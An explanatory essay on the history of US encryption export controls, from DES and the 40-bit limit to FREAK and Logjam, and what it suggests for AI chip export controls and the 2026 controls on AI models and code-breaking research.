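# National-security arguments in technology regulation: what the encryption policy fights predict for AI

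## Background: encryption, export control and security framing

Encryption scrambles information so that only someone with the right key can read it. From the 1970s until 2000, the United States government tried to limit how strong civilian encryption could be and who abroad could have it. People often call the resulting disputes the crypto wars. Officials defended the limits on national-security grounds, and many people who now want limits on artificial intelligence (AI) also cite national security. Since 2022 the government has applied the same body of law, export control, to advanced AI chips, and in June 2026 it used that law on two models made by the AI company Anthropic.

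### What encryption does, and who wants it weak or strong

An encryption program uses a key, which is a long number, and a fixed procedure, called an algorithm, to turn a message into something that looks like noise. The recipient uses a key to reverse the procedure and recover the message. The algorithm can be public because the secrecy depends on the key.

An eavesdropper without the key can still try every possible one. A key of *n* bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so each added bit doubles the work. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion values. A 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many, and a 128-bit key has roughly 300 trillion trillion times as many as a 40-bit key. Key length sets only an upper limit on security, because a flaw in the algorithm can let an attacker skip most of the search.

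In older encryption systems, both sides needed the same secret key, so they had to meet or trust a courier first. Public-key encryption, which academic researchers published in the 1970s, removed that step. Each person publishes one key for locking messages and keeps a second, private key for unlocking them. A customer can therefore send a card number safely to a shop they have never dealt with.

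Until the 1970s, cryptography was largely the domain of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own, according to the National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996). Strong encryption makes foreign communications harder to intercept, and police worry that it will also defeat their wiretaps. That worry was behind the Clipper chip of 1993, a device for encrypting telephone calls that kept a spare key for the government, and it returned in 2015, when the FBI's director told senators that encryption was putting evidence out of reach, as Brookings' *A brief history of U.S. encryption policy* recounts. But banks need strong encryption to move money, citizens want private conversations, and manufacturers expect foreign customers to avoid a product with a known weakness.

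In 1977 the US government issued the Data Encryption Standard (DES), an algorithm from IBM, for its own unclassified use and recommended it to business. IBM's original had a 128-bit key, but the version issued after the National Security Agency (NSA) gave its advice had a 56-bit key. The National Research Council notes that some of the NSA's other changes seem to have strengthened DES against a form of attack that few outsiders then knew about. Together, the changes are roughly what one would expect if the NSA wanted American data to be safe from most attackers but perhaps not from itself. However, a congressional review concluded that IBM had made the changes freely.

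### How an export licence works

An export control forbids sending listed goods, software or knowledge abroad without a government licence. The main American lists are the State Department's Munitions List, for items that are "inherently military in character", and the Commerce Department's Commerce Control List, which mainly covers "dual-use" items, those with both civilian and military uses.

The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (2021) describes the commercial licensing procedure. An exporter looks up the item's classification, and whether a licence is needed then depends on the destination, the buyer and the intended use. An unlisted product may also need one if it is going to a foreign military. Once Commerce registers an application, it has nine days to grant it, refuse it, return it, ask for more information or pass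 it to other departments. State, Defense and Energy may all review it, and each has 30 days to make a recommendation. Disagreements go through three levels of committee, which must finish within 90 days, and can then go to the president, who has no deadline.

An applicant who is refused an export license gets reasons and may appeal. One possible ground is foreign availability, which means that a non-American supplier sells a comparable product in large enough quantities to make the control ineffective. Since 1969, Congress has told officials to consider this, on the view that such a control loses American firms business without keeping the product from anyone.

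In the mid-1990s, most encryption products with keys longer than 40 bits were on the US Munitions List, alongside weapons, unless the State Department agreed to transfer control over them to the Commerce Department. The NSA advised both departments. The choice of list affected how the same product was judged. Congress had written the commercial export statute to balance security against trade, whereas munitions licensing started from the premise that the product was military equipment.

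Export law also covers conversations inside the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* (2016), a regulation from the Commerce office that runs the commercial list, counts the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the country as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. The reasoning is that the person could take the knowledge abroad. The regulation covers source code, which people write and read, but exempts object code, which machines run. The rule doesn't apply to permanent residents or naturalized citizens, as the Bureau's *Deemed exports* explains. A demonstration, an oral briefing or a site visit can count as a release, according to Boston College's guide *Key Definitions*. Commerce counts only a person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency, while State's rules count every one the person has ever held.

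In 2019 Commerce reviewed 1,320 licences of this kind, about 4% of all its applications, and some 44% of them concerned Chinese nationals. These licences are few, but the idea behind them has caused disproportionate trouble. In the late 1970s an NSA employee unofficially warned a professional society of engineers that a talk by Stanford researchers on public-key encryption might break export law, since foreigners could hear it. The researchers consulted the university's lawyers and gave the talk. Nationality was at issue again in June 2026. The law firm Steptoe notes that the order on Anthropic's models restricted access by foreign nationals, and that Anthropic shut the models off for everyone instead of sorting its users. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) reports that the models stayed off for 18 days.

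### Security framing

These laws let officials treat a technology as a security matter, but they don't explain why officials do so for one technology and not another. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde offered an answer in their 1998 book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*. They called the process of turning an issue into a security matter "securitization"; a plainer name is security framing.

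Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) describes how securitization works. Someone with standing, usually a minister or another member of an elite, declares that something people value faces an immediate threat to its existence. The threatened thing, called the "referent object", is most often the state. If an audience accepts the claim, the government can take emergency measures that the normal rules would forbid. A declaration that nobody accepts remains only a "securitizing move".

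The theory describes how people come to treat something as a threat, but it doesn't assess how large the danger is. Traffic accidents kill far more people each year than terrorists do, yet governments have used terrorism, not traffic accidents, to justify mass surveillance and the suspension of civil rights. A threat that is treated this way can still be real.

Securitization theory is weak on how to tell when an issue has been securitized. Buzan and his co-authors required only that the security claim resonate enough to make emergency measures defensible. *‘Securitization’ revisited*, a review of later research, calls such criteria vague. One scholar proposed a change in policy as the sign, but policies change by degrees. The review advises looking for the "enabling audience", whose assent empowers the government to act. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Tony Blair failed to win over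 the British public, but Parliament's agreement was enough for him to proceed. McDonald (2008), in *Securitization and the Construction of Security*, objects that the theory focuses too much on leaders' speeches at single moments, when officials can also build up a security issue gradually through routine bureaucratic practice.

These points suggest three questions to ask about a technology. Did someone in authority publicly tie it to national security? Did those whose consent mattered, whether legislators, judges or the companies that had to comply, accept that claim? Did the government then do something it could not have done to an ordinary product, such as keeping its reasons secret or letting an intelligence agency decide? A yes to the first question alone shows only that someone made the security argument.

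Events of late 2026 are a good test of the textbook sequence, though they fit it only partly. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported that on 2 December the NSA and two other federal offices announced that AI companies had made discoveries affecting the security of some encryption now in use. Days later a Reuters story, carried by The Jerusalem Post as *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already paused AI research on cryptography at the NSA's request. The agency was also considering security clearances for people doing such work and a first look at any significant findings, but Reuters could not establish whether these proposals would become formal rules. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said publicly that the government was right to make these decisions. So the companies had consented, and the measures were unusual,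 since governments have rarely used clearances to restrict theoretical science. But the declaration of an existential threat is hard to find. The three offices' statement denied any "immediate and widespread threat", and the pauses at Google and Anthropic began in October and November, before any announcement. This looks more like the quiet practice that McDonald describes than the textbook sequence.

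Encryption also fits the textbook account poorly because nobody had to argue for putting it under the security agencies' control. They already controlled it when banks and academics took it up, and the encryption policy fights were about ending that control. AI developed as a commercial and academic technology, and the argument is about whether to put it under the agencies' control. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025), a paper on artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people at most kinds of intellectual work), predicts that claims of a security threat meet more resistance where people have direct experience of a technology. If so, encryption should have become harder to present as a weapon once millions of people were shopping with it, and everyday chatbots should be harder to present that way than systems nobody has yet used. This is a plausible theoretical prediction, not a measured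 result.

### Security hawks and risk-reduction advocates

Security hawks and risk-reduction advocates both argue for controls on AI in the language of threat, and they are easily confused. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026), a comparison of AI policy in the United States, the European Union and China, treats talk of existential risk from AI as a securitizing move like any other. But the two groups differ in what they say is under threat. Security hawks want controls mainly to keep an advantage over a rival state, or to preserve what intelligence agencies and police can see. Risk-reduction advocates want them mainly to make large-scale harm from the technology less likely, whoever holds it. A quick test is whether they would still want the controls if the rival state had no AI industry.

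National-security hawks and AI safety advocates both have reason to support chip export controls, the American limits since October 2022 on selling advanced AI chips to China. The hawks want to preserve the American lead, and the advocates want fewer developers to be able to build dangerous systems. They disagree about a rule that would make American companies hold back a new model until it passed safety tests, even if a Chinese competitor released a similar one first. Advocates see that restraint as the purpose of regulation, while hawks think it would make the United States lose its lead.

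People support export controls for different reasons. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) considers them as a way to limit the danger from models whose weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) anyone can download, since developers lose control of weights once they publish them. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, says export controls can keep AI laboratories in line (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*). Many people hold both sets of reasons, so the labels "hawk" and "risk-reduction advocate" describe arguments better than they describe people. In the encryption fights, the side that favored control had plenty of hawks and very few risk-reduction advocates. Those who worried most about harm to the public tended to want stronger encryption.

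### The main dates

The National Research Council and Brookings record most of the events up to 2016.

- 1977: The government issues DES, with a 56-bit key.
- 1980: Researchers begin submitting cryptography papers to the NSA for voluntary review.
- 1993: The White House announces the Clipper chip.
- 1996: President Clinton moves commercial encryption from the Munitions List to the Commerce list.
- 2000: The Commerce Department greatly simplifies encryption exports.
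- 2013: Documents from Edward Snowden expose Bullrun, a secret NSA programme against encryption.
- 2016: The FBI tries to force Apple to unlock an iPhone, then gets in without Apple's help.
- October 2022: The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China.
- June 2026: The Commerce Department puts two Anthropic models under export control.
- December 2026: Reuters reports that the NSA is weighing limits on AI code-breaking research.

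People compare AI with encryption because the two have real similarities. Both are dual-use, both spread as files that anyone with a copy can copy again, and American companies and American export law have been central to both. Both also raise a constitutional question. Litigants in the 1990s argued that encryption code was protected speech, and Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, finds it unclear whether model weights are. But people who draw the comparison, or decline to, are usually arguing for something. LMG Security's *Washington Calls AI a Weapon* (2026) found "ghosts of the crypto wars" in the June order, then advised security managers, the firm's own market, on how to respond. Altman called encryption "a little bit of special case", which lets OpenAI accept the government's authority over code-breaking without conceding it over the rest of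 AI. Mike Masnick, a critic of the June order, observed in a post under Techdirt's *export controls* heading that investors who had accused the Biden administration of planning to shut down powerful models seemed relaxed when the Trump administration did it. Both supporters and opponents of AI controls can find support in the history of encryption controls, which held for decades before collapsing in 2000.

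## Export licences and key-length limits on encryption

The US government used its rules for weapons to control sales of encryption abroad, but no law limited the encryption people could use inside the country. The export rules still weakened the encryption that many Americans used at home, and their remnants were making websites vulnerable as late as 2015.

### The NSA, DES and the academics

The NSA could shape civilian encryption before any product reached the export office, through the government's own technical standard and through researchers' papers.

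The NSA largely got what it wanted in the standard, DES. Shortening the key from IBM's original design cut the number of keys an attacker had to try by a factor of about 4.7 billion trillion. According to a Senate report quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* (2001), the NSA certified that the finished algorithm was, to the best of its knowledge, free of statistical or mathematical weaknesses. The certification may well have been accurate, since the short key was a separate weakness.

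DES then spread widely. The National Research Council records that by 1986 the NSA had certified more than 400 products that used it. The agency then announced that it would stop endorsing DES products after 1988 and promote classified hardware designs instead. Banks and other heavy users worried about the cost of replacing their equipment. Their concern was one reason Congress passed the Computer Security Act of 1987, which gave responsibility for civilian standards to an agency of the Commerce Department.

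The NSA had less success with academics. In the late 1970s it put a secrecy order on a patent application by George Davida, a professor at the University of Wisconsin, but later lifted the order. In 1980 it offered to replace the National Science Foundation as the funder of all unclassified cryptography research, which would have let it review every proposal for secrecy. The White House decided that both agencies would keep funding the work.

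The NSA also asked the American Council on Education to form a study group, which recommended a two-year trial of voluntary review in which researchers would send the agency their papers before publishing them. EFF, a civil liberties group that fought the controls, recounts in *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) About the Electronic Frontier Foundation's "DES Cracker" Machine* (1998) that many scientists were furious because the study group had accepted the government's security claims without the clearances needed to check them. The review began in 1980 and was still running in 1996, by which time the NSA had asked for only a few changes, and the National Research Council saw no long-term chilling effect on research. But a voluntary scheme could not keep the mathematics secret either, so the NSA's real leverage was over products.

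### How a product got its licence

The National Research Council described the licensing system in 1996, after hearing from both the agencies and the companies. The State Department's arms regulations covered any software "with the capability of maintaining secrecy or confidentiality of information", so a word processor that could lock a file fell under the same heading as a military cipher machine. Until 1983 the Munitions List covered every cryptographic product. The government later exempted some, such as products that only checked passwords and those made for banking transactions. But State and the NSA also claimed control over programs that contained no encryption but had a socket where users could plug in their own, even though the regulations didn't mention such programs.

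A company that wanted to export usually went to the NSA before filing anything, to find out what the agency would accept, and might then change the product. It then applied to the State Department for either a munitions licence or a ruling that the product belonged on the Commerce list. The ruling was more valuable because the government then reviewed the product only once and the company could sell it abroad fairly freely. The NSA assessed how each export would affect national security, and the State Department made the decision.

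The State Department had no deadline for deciding on munitions licence applications. It could refuse a licence on the general ground that the export was against the national interest, and its reasons could be classified. Applicants could not appeal to an independent body, and the courts could not review the decision.

Officials said they approved nearly all export licence applications, often within weeks. Companies replied that they never filed the applications the NSA had discouraged, and that the official processing times left out months of earlier talks. Both accounts can be true. Some companies would criticize the system only in confidence because they feared how officials would treat their next application. One was still waiting, after more than a year, for permission to use its own software to communicate with its foreign offices, a request that its government contacts had called a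 rubber stamp.

Classifying encryption as a munition could hold up exports for reasons unrelated to codebreaking. When an American bank wanted encryption for its branch in China, the State Department held up the export because of China's human rights record, since sanctions policy treated the software as arms. A Swiss firm got the contract. The NSA sometimes took the blame for such refusals, although it had been willing to approve the sales.

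### The 40-bit deal

In 1992 the government and the Software Publishers Association, a trade group, agreed that mass-market software would move automatically to the Commerce list if it used one of two named algorithms, RC2 or RC4, with a 40-bit key and did not let users change the encryption. The program could exchange its 40-bit keys using public-key encryption, but the public keys had to be 512 bits or shorter. Public keys must be much longer than ordinary keys to provide the same security, because an attacker can work out the private key by factoring a large number instead of guessing. Even for a public key, 512 bits is short. To prove that a product complied, the company encrypted test data with a key that State supplied and sent back the result.

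The National Research Council looked for an analysis behind the 40-bit limit, found none, and concluded that the number was most likely a political compromise. The State Department published the detailed conditions in a newsletter, not in the official register of regulations, so it could change them without asking for public comment.

The 40-bit limit applied only to exports, but American software companies made about half their sales abroad. Although writing a second version with a longer key cost relatively little, marketing, manufacturing and supporting two versions for years cost much more, and the two had to work together. Few customers at home would pay enough extra for strong encryption to justify this, since they bought a spreadsheet or a browser for other reasons, so it made sense to sell everyone the version that would pass export review.

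Netscape sold a web browser with strong encryption in shops, but offered a weaker version as a free download because foreigners could download it too. Far more Americans used the weaker version. Microsoft shipped Windows NT 4 worldwide with a 40-bit encryption module that American customers could replace, though the National Research Council expected that many would not. The FBI told the Council's committee that export controls "may well have slowed" the spread of encryption products in the United States. The Bureau had reason to welcome this, because it worried about losing its ability to wiretap. Export controls had given the government some of the domestic limits on encryption that Congress had never enacted, whether or not anyone had planned this.

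### PGP and the printed page

The deal worked on companies with products to sell, but not on people who gave their software away. In 1991 Philip Zimmermann, an American programmer, released PGP (Pretty Good Privacy), a free program that let ordinary people encrypt their email with public-key cryptography. Someone else posted it to an internet discussion group. Zimmermann had said that nobody should use it outside the United States, but anyone abroad could copy it. The Customs Service opened a criminal investigation into whether this broke the export laws, and in 1993 Zimmermann learned that he was a target. The Justice Department closed the case in January 1996 without charging him. By then PGP was among the most widely used programs for secure email.

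The National Research Council found some logic in investigating one programmer over PGP, even though the program was already abroad. Two foreign copies were no danger to American intelligence, but 20 million might be. The law did not distinguish between these cases, so officials worried about mass use had only the broad export ban to work with.

The same regulations treated paper and disks differently. Bruce Schneier's textbook *Applied Cryptography* contained working source code, and its American edition came with a disk of the same code. When the engineer Philip Karn asked the State Department for a ruling, it allowed export of the book but not the disk. Supporters of PGP took advantage of this difference. In 1995 MIT Press published the program's source code as a book, which a reader abroad could scan into a computer.

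Officials could answer that typing or scanning takes work and introduces errors, and that such controls depend on many small obstacles, none of them decisive. They also feared that approving the disk for export would make it hard to refuse other source code. These arguments are reasonable if the aim is delay, but they persuaded few people outside government. The National Research Council wrote that the export regime, when pushed to an extreme, "appears to be manifestly ridiculous".

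### What delay bought the agencies

The intelligence agencies wanted to delay the spread of strong encryption but did not expect to stop it. Senior officials accepted that interception would become harder in the long run. Much of the world's communications was still unencrypted, and the agencies feared losing access to a large share of it if American software came with strong encryption switched on by default. The police had a similar worry. In a November memorandum, the White House (1996) warned that international criminal organizations could use encryption to threaten the safety of Americans and others.

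The case that the controls worked was better than their critics allowed. American companies made over half of the world's information technology sales, and a study by the Commerce Department and the NSA found no general-purpose foreign software with encryption built in. Critics pointed to a survey by the security firm Trusted Information Systems, which counted 1,181 cryptographic products worldwide by March 1996. But most foreign products were separate security programs, which people use less than features built into software they already have. When the National Research Council read the manuals and brochures for some of them, it found alarming flaws. One program accepted a single-character key. The council didn't think comparable American products were better on average, but it concluded that the controls had done a fair amount to slow the use of encryption around the world.

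The export controls did little against the hardest targets, since major powers built their own ciphers. No one could say how much of the delay in the spread of encryption was due to the controls. Few Americans used encryption either, although they could legally buy it at any strength, so indifference probably explains part of the delay.

The agencies also learned how American encryption products worked, because exporters had to show them to the government, often including the source code. Foreign competitors did not have to do this. The benefit would last only as long as American firms led the market, and the controls gave customers a reason to buy from foreign firms instead. Green (2015), in *Attack of the week*, recalls that American companies hired foreign developers to write their encryption because it was easier to import than to export. In 1996 one of them, RSA Data Security, announced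 a partnership with the Chinese government, whose scientists would develop new encryption software.

The National Research Council estimated that the controls affected a market of at least a few hundred million dollars a year, and thought the true figure could be more than a hundred times higher. The value of the intelligence is secret, so outsiders can't compare the two. Their best evidence comes from the Council's committee. Members received security clearances to examine the government's claims, as EFF points out, and the committee still recommended a "judicious transition toward the broad use of cryptography".

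### The 1996 order

The Clinton administration announced a new policy on 1 October 1996, and on 15 November the president signed Executive Order 13026, which moved commercial encryption from the Munitions List to the Commerce list. In an accompanying memorandum, the White House cited the growing use of encryption to protect private data and the market's importance to the economy.

The new policy also let a company export 56-bit products for two years if it committed to developing products with key recovery, a scheme in which an approved third party holds a spare key that the government can obtain. Products that already had key recovery could be exported with keys of any length. The privacy group EPIC read the plan to mean that exports of 56-bit products without key recovery would again be forbidden after the two years.

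*Modifications to Encryption Proposal* (Deutch, 1996) shows the bargaining behind encryption export policy. That September, John Deutch, then director of central intelligence, sent Vice President Al Gore changes that Gore had requested to limit the harm to law enforcement. Under the revised plan, a company would submit its product to the NSA for review, along with a detailed plan for data recovery, and its first export licence would last only six months.

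Encryption had changed departments, but it was still treated as a special case. The order exempted it from the rule that officials must consider foreign availability. The Justice Department gained a vote on encryption exports, a sign that the policy now concerned wiretaps as well as foreign intelligence. The Congressional Research Service notes that the order also said encryption software needed controls because of what it could do. That wording mattered to the court cases about whether source code was speech. Under the memorandum published with Clinton (1996), *Executive Order 13026*, encryption was to return to the Munitions List if Congress passed a new export law too weak to maintain adequate controls.

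### What 40, 56 and 128 bits were worth

A 56-bit key was much stronger than a 40-bit one, but how much protection it gave depended on how fast an attacker could try keys, and outsiders were getting faster. In the summer of 1995, Damien Doligez, a researcher at the French institute INRIA, used about 120 workstations and a few parallel computers to find a 40-bit Netscape key in eight days. In January 1996, an MIT student also took eight days, using a single $83,000 graphics computer that tested about 830,000 keys a second.

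The FBI's director and the NSA's deputy director told a House committee in June 1997 that the government couldn't break messages encrypted with 56-bit keys by trying every key. The NSA's William Crowell said a $3 million supercomputer would need 7,000 years to find a 64-bit key. A Justice Department official testified in 1998 that 14,000 personal computers had taken more than four months to break one 56-bit message.

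To prove them wrong, EFF built a machine in which an ordinary personal computer controlled about 1,500 custom chips that did nothing but try DES keys. By the end of the run it had 37,050 search units, each trying 2.5 million keys a second. The project had a budget of about $210,000, including $130,000 for materials, and fewer than ten people worked on it, all part-time. EFF reported that the machine started on a public challenge on 13 July 1998 and found the key 56 hours later. It had tried 17.9 quadrillion keys, or 24.8% of the total, at an average of 88.8 billion a second. The decrypted message read "It's time for those 128-, 192-, and 256-bit keys", according to EFF's press release.

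EFF was somewhat lucky, since a search has to cover half the keys on average. Dividing the number of keys by the machine's average speed gives the time for a full search:

| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try every key | Average time to find the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 12 seconds | 6 seconds |
| 56 bits | 72 quadrillion | 9.4 days | 4.7 days |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1.2 × 10²⁰ years | 6 × 10¹⁹ years |

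The time in the last row is billions of times the age of the universe, and a million such machines would still need thousands of times that age. Fourteen of EFF's machines would have cost about $3 million and could have tried every 64-bit key in under six months. Crowell's answer may have been accurate for the general-purpose supercomputer he was talking about, but it was a poor guide to what a determined attacker could do. The cryptographer Michael Wiener had published a design for a million-dollar DES-cracking machine in 1993.

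Volunteers had already broken DES keys by linking thousands of computers over the internet. Whitfield Diffie, a co-inventor of public-key encryption, pointed out that nobody could use such a public effort to read a real secret message, but a machine in a private room could read one unnoticed. EFF published the machine's full design only as a printed book, because putting it online might have broken the export rules. Later in 1998, the administration dropped the key-recovery condition for exports of 56-bit encryption, which a small nonprofit could by then break.

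### FREAK and Logjam

The government lifted most of the limits in 2000, but the software that companies had written to comply with them stayed in use. When Netscape had designed SSL, the system that protects web connections, American servers had to support browsers with strong encryption at home and weak encryption abroad. So the browser and server began each connection by selecting an encryption method that both supported, and the options included weak "export-grade" methods. SSL's successor, TLS, kept these methods. By 2015 modern browsers no longer offered them, and most engineers assumed they had largely disappeared.

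In March 2015 researchers announced FREAK, an attack that forced browsers to use them. Green explains how it worked:

1. The browser asks the server for a normal connection using RSA, a common kind of public-key encryption.
2. An attacker on the network between them changes this into a request for export-grade RSA.
3. The server replies with a 512-bit key, the largest that the old rules allowed, and signs it as genuine.
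4. Because of a bug, the browser accepts the weak key, although it never asked for one.
5. The attacker factors the key and can then read and alter everything that passes.

Factoring an export key took about 7.5 hours and $104 of rented computing. That would be too slow to attack a single visit to a website, but common server software created one export key when it started up and reused it until the next restart. An attacker who factored that key could break into connections until the server restarted.

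On the day of the announcement, 36.7% of web servers with browser-trusted certificates accepted export-grade RSA, according to Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues (2015), who scanned the public internet daily. The share was 26.3% among all servers offering encrypted web pages and 9.6% among the million most popular domains. The NSA's website and the FBI's page for reporting tips were both vulnerable. The percentages count vulnerable servers, not break-ins, and an attack also required the bug in the visitor's browser. Repairs were quick where a few large companies ran many of the servers. By 10 March the share had fallen to 6.5% among servers with trusted certificates, but only to 8.5% among the top million domains.

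Logjam, an attack that researchers announced in May 2015, targeted a different method called Diffie-Hellman, in which two computers use a large prime number to agree on a secret key. The export-grade version used primes of at most 512 bits. As in FREAK, the attacker changed the browser's request to one for the export-grade version, but Logjam exploited a flaw in the design of TLS itself. The server signed the prime it sent but not the name of the method it had chosen, so the attacker could pass off the weak prime as part of a normal connection.

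The attacker then had to solve a hard mathematical problem, but most of the work depended only on the prime, and thousands of sites shared the same primes. In *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (2015), Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues spent a week on the preparatory calculations for each of the two most common primes, after which they could break an individual connection in about 70 seconds. They found that 8.4% of the million most popular domains were vulnerable, as were 3.4% of web servers with trusted certificates and 14.8% of the mail servers that offered encryption when passing on email.

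Green concluded that encryption backdoors "are never worth it". FREAK and Logjam aren't enough to prove that, because they provide no evidence about the intelligence that the controls preserved. The export rules also weren't solely to blame. Programmers wrote the FREAK bug, the designers of TLS left the gap that Logjam used, and server operators had 15 years to switch the old methods off. But both attacks depended on forcing people onto a weak option that was in the software because the rules had once required it. The weak option even spread after the rules had ended. Most sites vulnerable to Logjam used the same prime, which first appeared in Apache, a widely used web server program, in 2005, five years after the government had stopped requiring the weak option.

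## Chip export controls: performance limits applied to AI hardware

In October 2022 the Commerce Department began requiring export licences for AI chips above a numerical performance limit, much as the State Department had used a numerical limit to control encryption. The aim was to restrict exports that would advance China's "military modernization and surveillance efforts", according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Developers train large AI models on thousands of specialized chips at once, and the American company Nvidia designs most of these chips.

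*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives three reasons why computing power is easier to control than data or algorithms. Outsiders can detect a large training run because it needs a lot of electricity and equipment, sellers can withhold chips, and officials can measure a chip's speed. Encryption software had only the last of these properties, since anyone could measure the length of a key but nobody could stop people from copying the program.

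### The 2022 rule

Under the first rule, a chip needed a licence for China only if it reached both of two limits. It had to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more, as Arent Fox's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022) records, and score at least 4,800 for processing speed. Training splits the work among many chips that constantly pass results to one another, so fast processors with slow connections spend much of their time waiting.

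The Commerce Department would normally refuse a licence to export restricted chips to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) also restricted certain chipmaking machines that would have helped China build its own chips. The limits on finished chips did not apply to deemed exports, which are transfers of technology to foreigners inside the United States. Rules on such transfers had worried cryptographers in the 1970s.

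The Commerce Department put the rule into force before asking for comments. Companies complained that only a few specialists could understand it and that others would give up lawful sales to be safe. A member of Congress passed on a constituent's warning that foreign products, including Chinese ones, would fill the gap. The Bureau of Industry and Security answered that it shared the concern about acting alone, but six months' notice would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile.

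### Total processing performance

Commerce calls its speed score total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits in each number

The formula multiplies by the number of bits because a chip can typically do about twice as many operations on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so its score is similar either way. The official definition counts a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations, uses whichever bit length gives the highest score, and adds up all the processing units on the chip. It excludes the doubled speeds that manufacturers advertise for calculations that skip zeros.

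Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, performs 624 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 624 × 8 = 4,992. With 16-bit numbers it performs 312 trillion, which gives the same TPP (312 × 16). The table shows the calculation for five chips, the last of them from Nvidia's rival AMD.

| Chip | 8-bit operations per second | TPP |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 624 trillion | 4,992 |
| Nvidia H100 | 1,979 trillion | 15,832 |
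| Nvidia H20 | 296 trillion | 2,368 |
| Nvidia H200 | 1,979 trillion | 15,832 |
| AMD MI325X | 2,615 trillion | 20,920 |

The 2022 limits fit the A100 closely. It exchanged data at exactly 600 gigabytes a second, and its TPP was 4% over the line.

### Chips built to fall below the line

Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, an A100 with its connection speed cut to 400 gigabytes a second, and later the H800, an H100 with a similar cut. Both chips kept the processing speed that mattered for AI, and they were legal to sell without a licence because the rules covered only chips that reached the limits for both processing and connection speed. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s.

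By then Commerce had closed the gap. Its October 2023 revision dropped the connection limit and added performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Density matters because a buyer could otherwise combine many small, efficient chips that each scored below the limit. Export Compliance Daily gives the new thresholds. The stricter category covered chips with:

- a TPP of at least 4,800, or
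- a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92.

A second category covered weaker chips with:

- a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, or
- a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92.

Commerce explained that chips below the 2022 limits were still useful for training. The revision also covered more countries and applied to Chinese companies' operations outside China.

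Nvidia then designed the H20, which avoided both categories. Its TPP of 2,368 is just below the 2,400 threshold, and its chip area of 814 square millimetres gives it a density of about 2.9, below the 3.2 threshold.

The H20 has 15% of an H100's total processing performance (TPP), but TPP does not measure memory. The H20 has 96 gigabytes of memory, against 80 in the usual H100, and reads it faster. Memory speed often limits a chip more than arithmetic speed does when the chip runs a finished model for users, so the H20 was much better at that job than its TPP suggested.

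Software companies had done the same thing with the 40-bit limit, selling whatever version the rules allowed. Regulators only loosened the encryption limits over time, but they have both tightened and loosened the chip limits. Customers couldn't make a 40-bit product more secure by buying more copies, but they can get more computing power by buying more chips. Seven H20s can do slightly more arithmetic than one H100, though the buyer pays for the extra chips and electricity and loses time moving data between the chips. A limit on each chip therefore makes a large training run more expensive but not impossible, and regulators have since tried to limit quantities as well.

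### The diffusion rule

In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued a much broader rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. The rule would have set up worldwide licensing for chips, with countries sorted into tiers. It would also have added a new control on the weights of advanced AI models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, unless the developer had published the weights.

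Commerce announced in a press release on 13 May 2025 that it planned to rescind and replace the rule, two days before companies had to start complying with most of it, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Chipmakers and allied governments had objected to the rule. The chip industry did not oppose export controls in general. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025) began its comments on the rule by calling such controls an important tool for national security.

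The rule remained in the regulations, unenforced, for another 18 months, and companies had to guess which parts still mattered. In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the head of Congress's audit office to decide whether the press release counted as a rule. In May 2026, as Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* describes, Commerce issued guidance reminding exporters that they still needed a licence to sell advanced chips to Chinese companies' foreign branches. Commerce formally removed most of the diffusion rule, including the entry for model weights, only in November 2026. It had suspended a worldwide licensing system with a press release, much as the State Department had set the conditions for 40-bit software in a newsletter. In both cases companies had to follow informal announcements to know what the government would allow.

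### The H20 ban, its reversal and the H200

The Trump administration first tightened the limits. In April 2025 it told Nvidia that the H20, and any chip that matched its memory or connection speeds, would need a licence to be exported to China. Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion, mostly for inventory and purchase commitments for the H20, which it had designed to comply with the previous rule. In July the government reversed itself and said it would grant the licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to pay the government 15% of the revenue from those sales. Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying the H20.

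After a summit with Xi Jinping later that year, President Trump said Nvidia could sell approved Chinese customers the H200, which has nearly seven times the H20's TPP. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into law in January. Commerce would now judge each licence application individually, rather than presume refusal, if the chip had a TPP below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The new TPP limit is almost nine times the one Nvidia built the H20 to avoid. This time the government set its limits around existing products, just above the MI325X.

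Sellers had to meet several conditions:

- Shipments of a chip to China could not exceed half the number shipped to American customers.
- The exporter had to certify that the sales would not delay American orders or use factory capacity needed for them.
- An independent American laboratory had to test samples from each shipment.
- The buyer had to screen its customers, and the exporter had to list remote users from China and seven other places.

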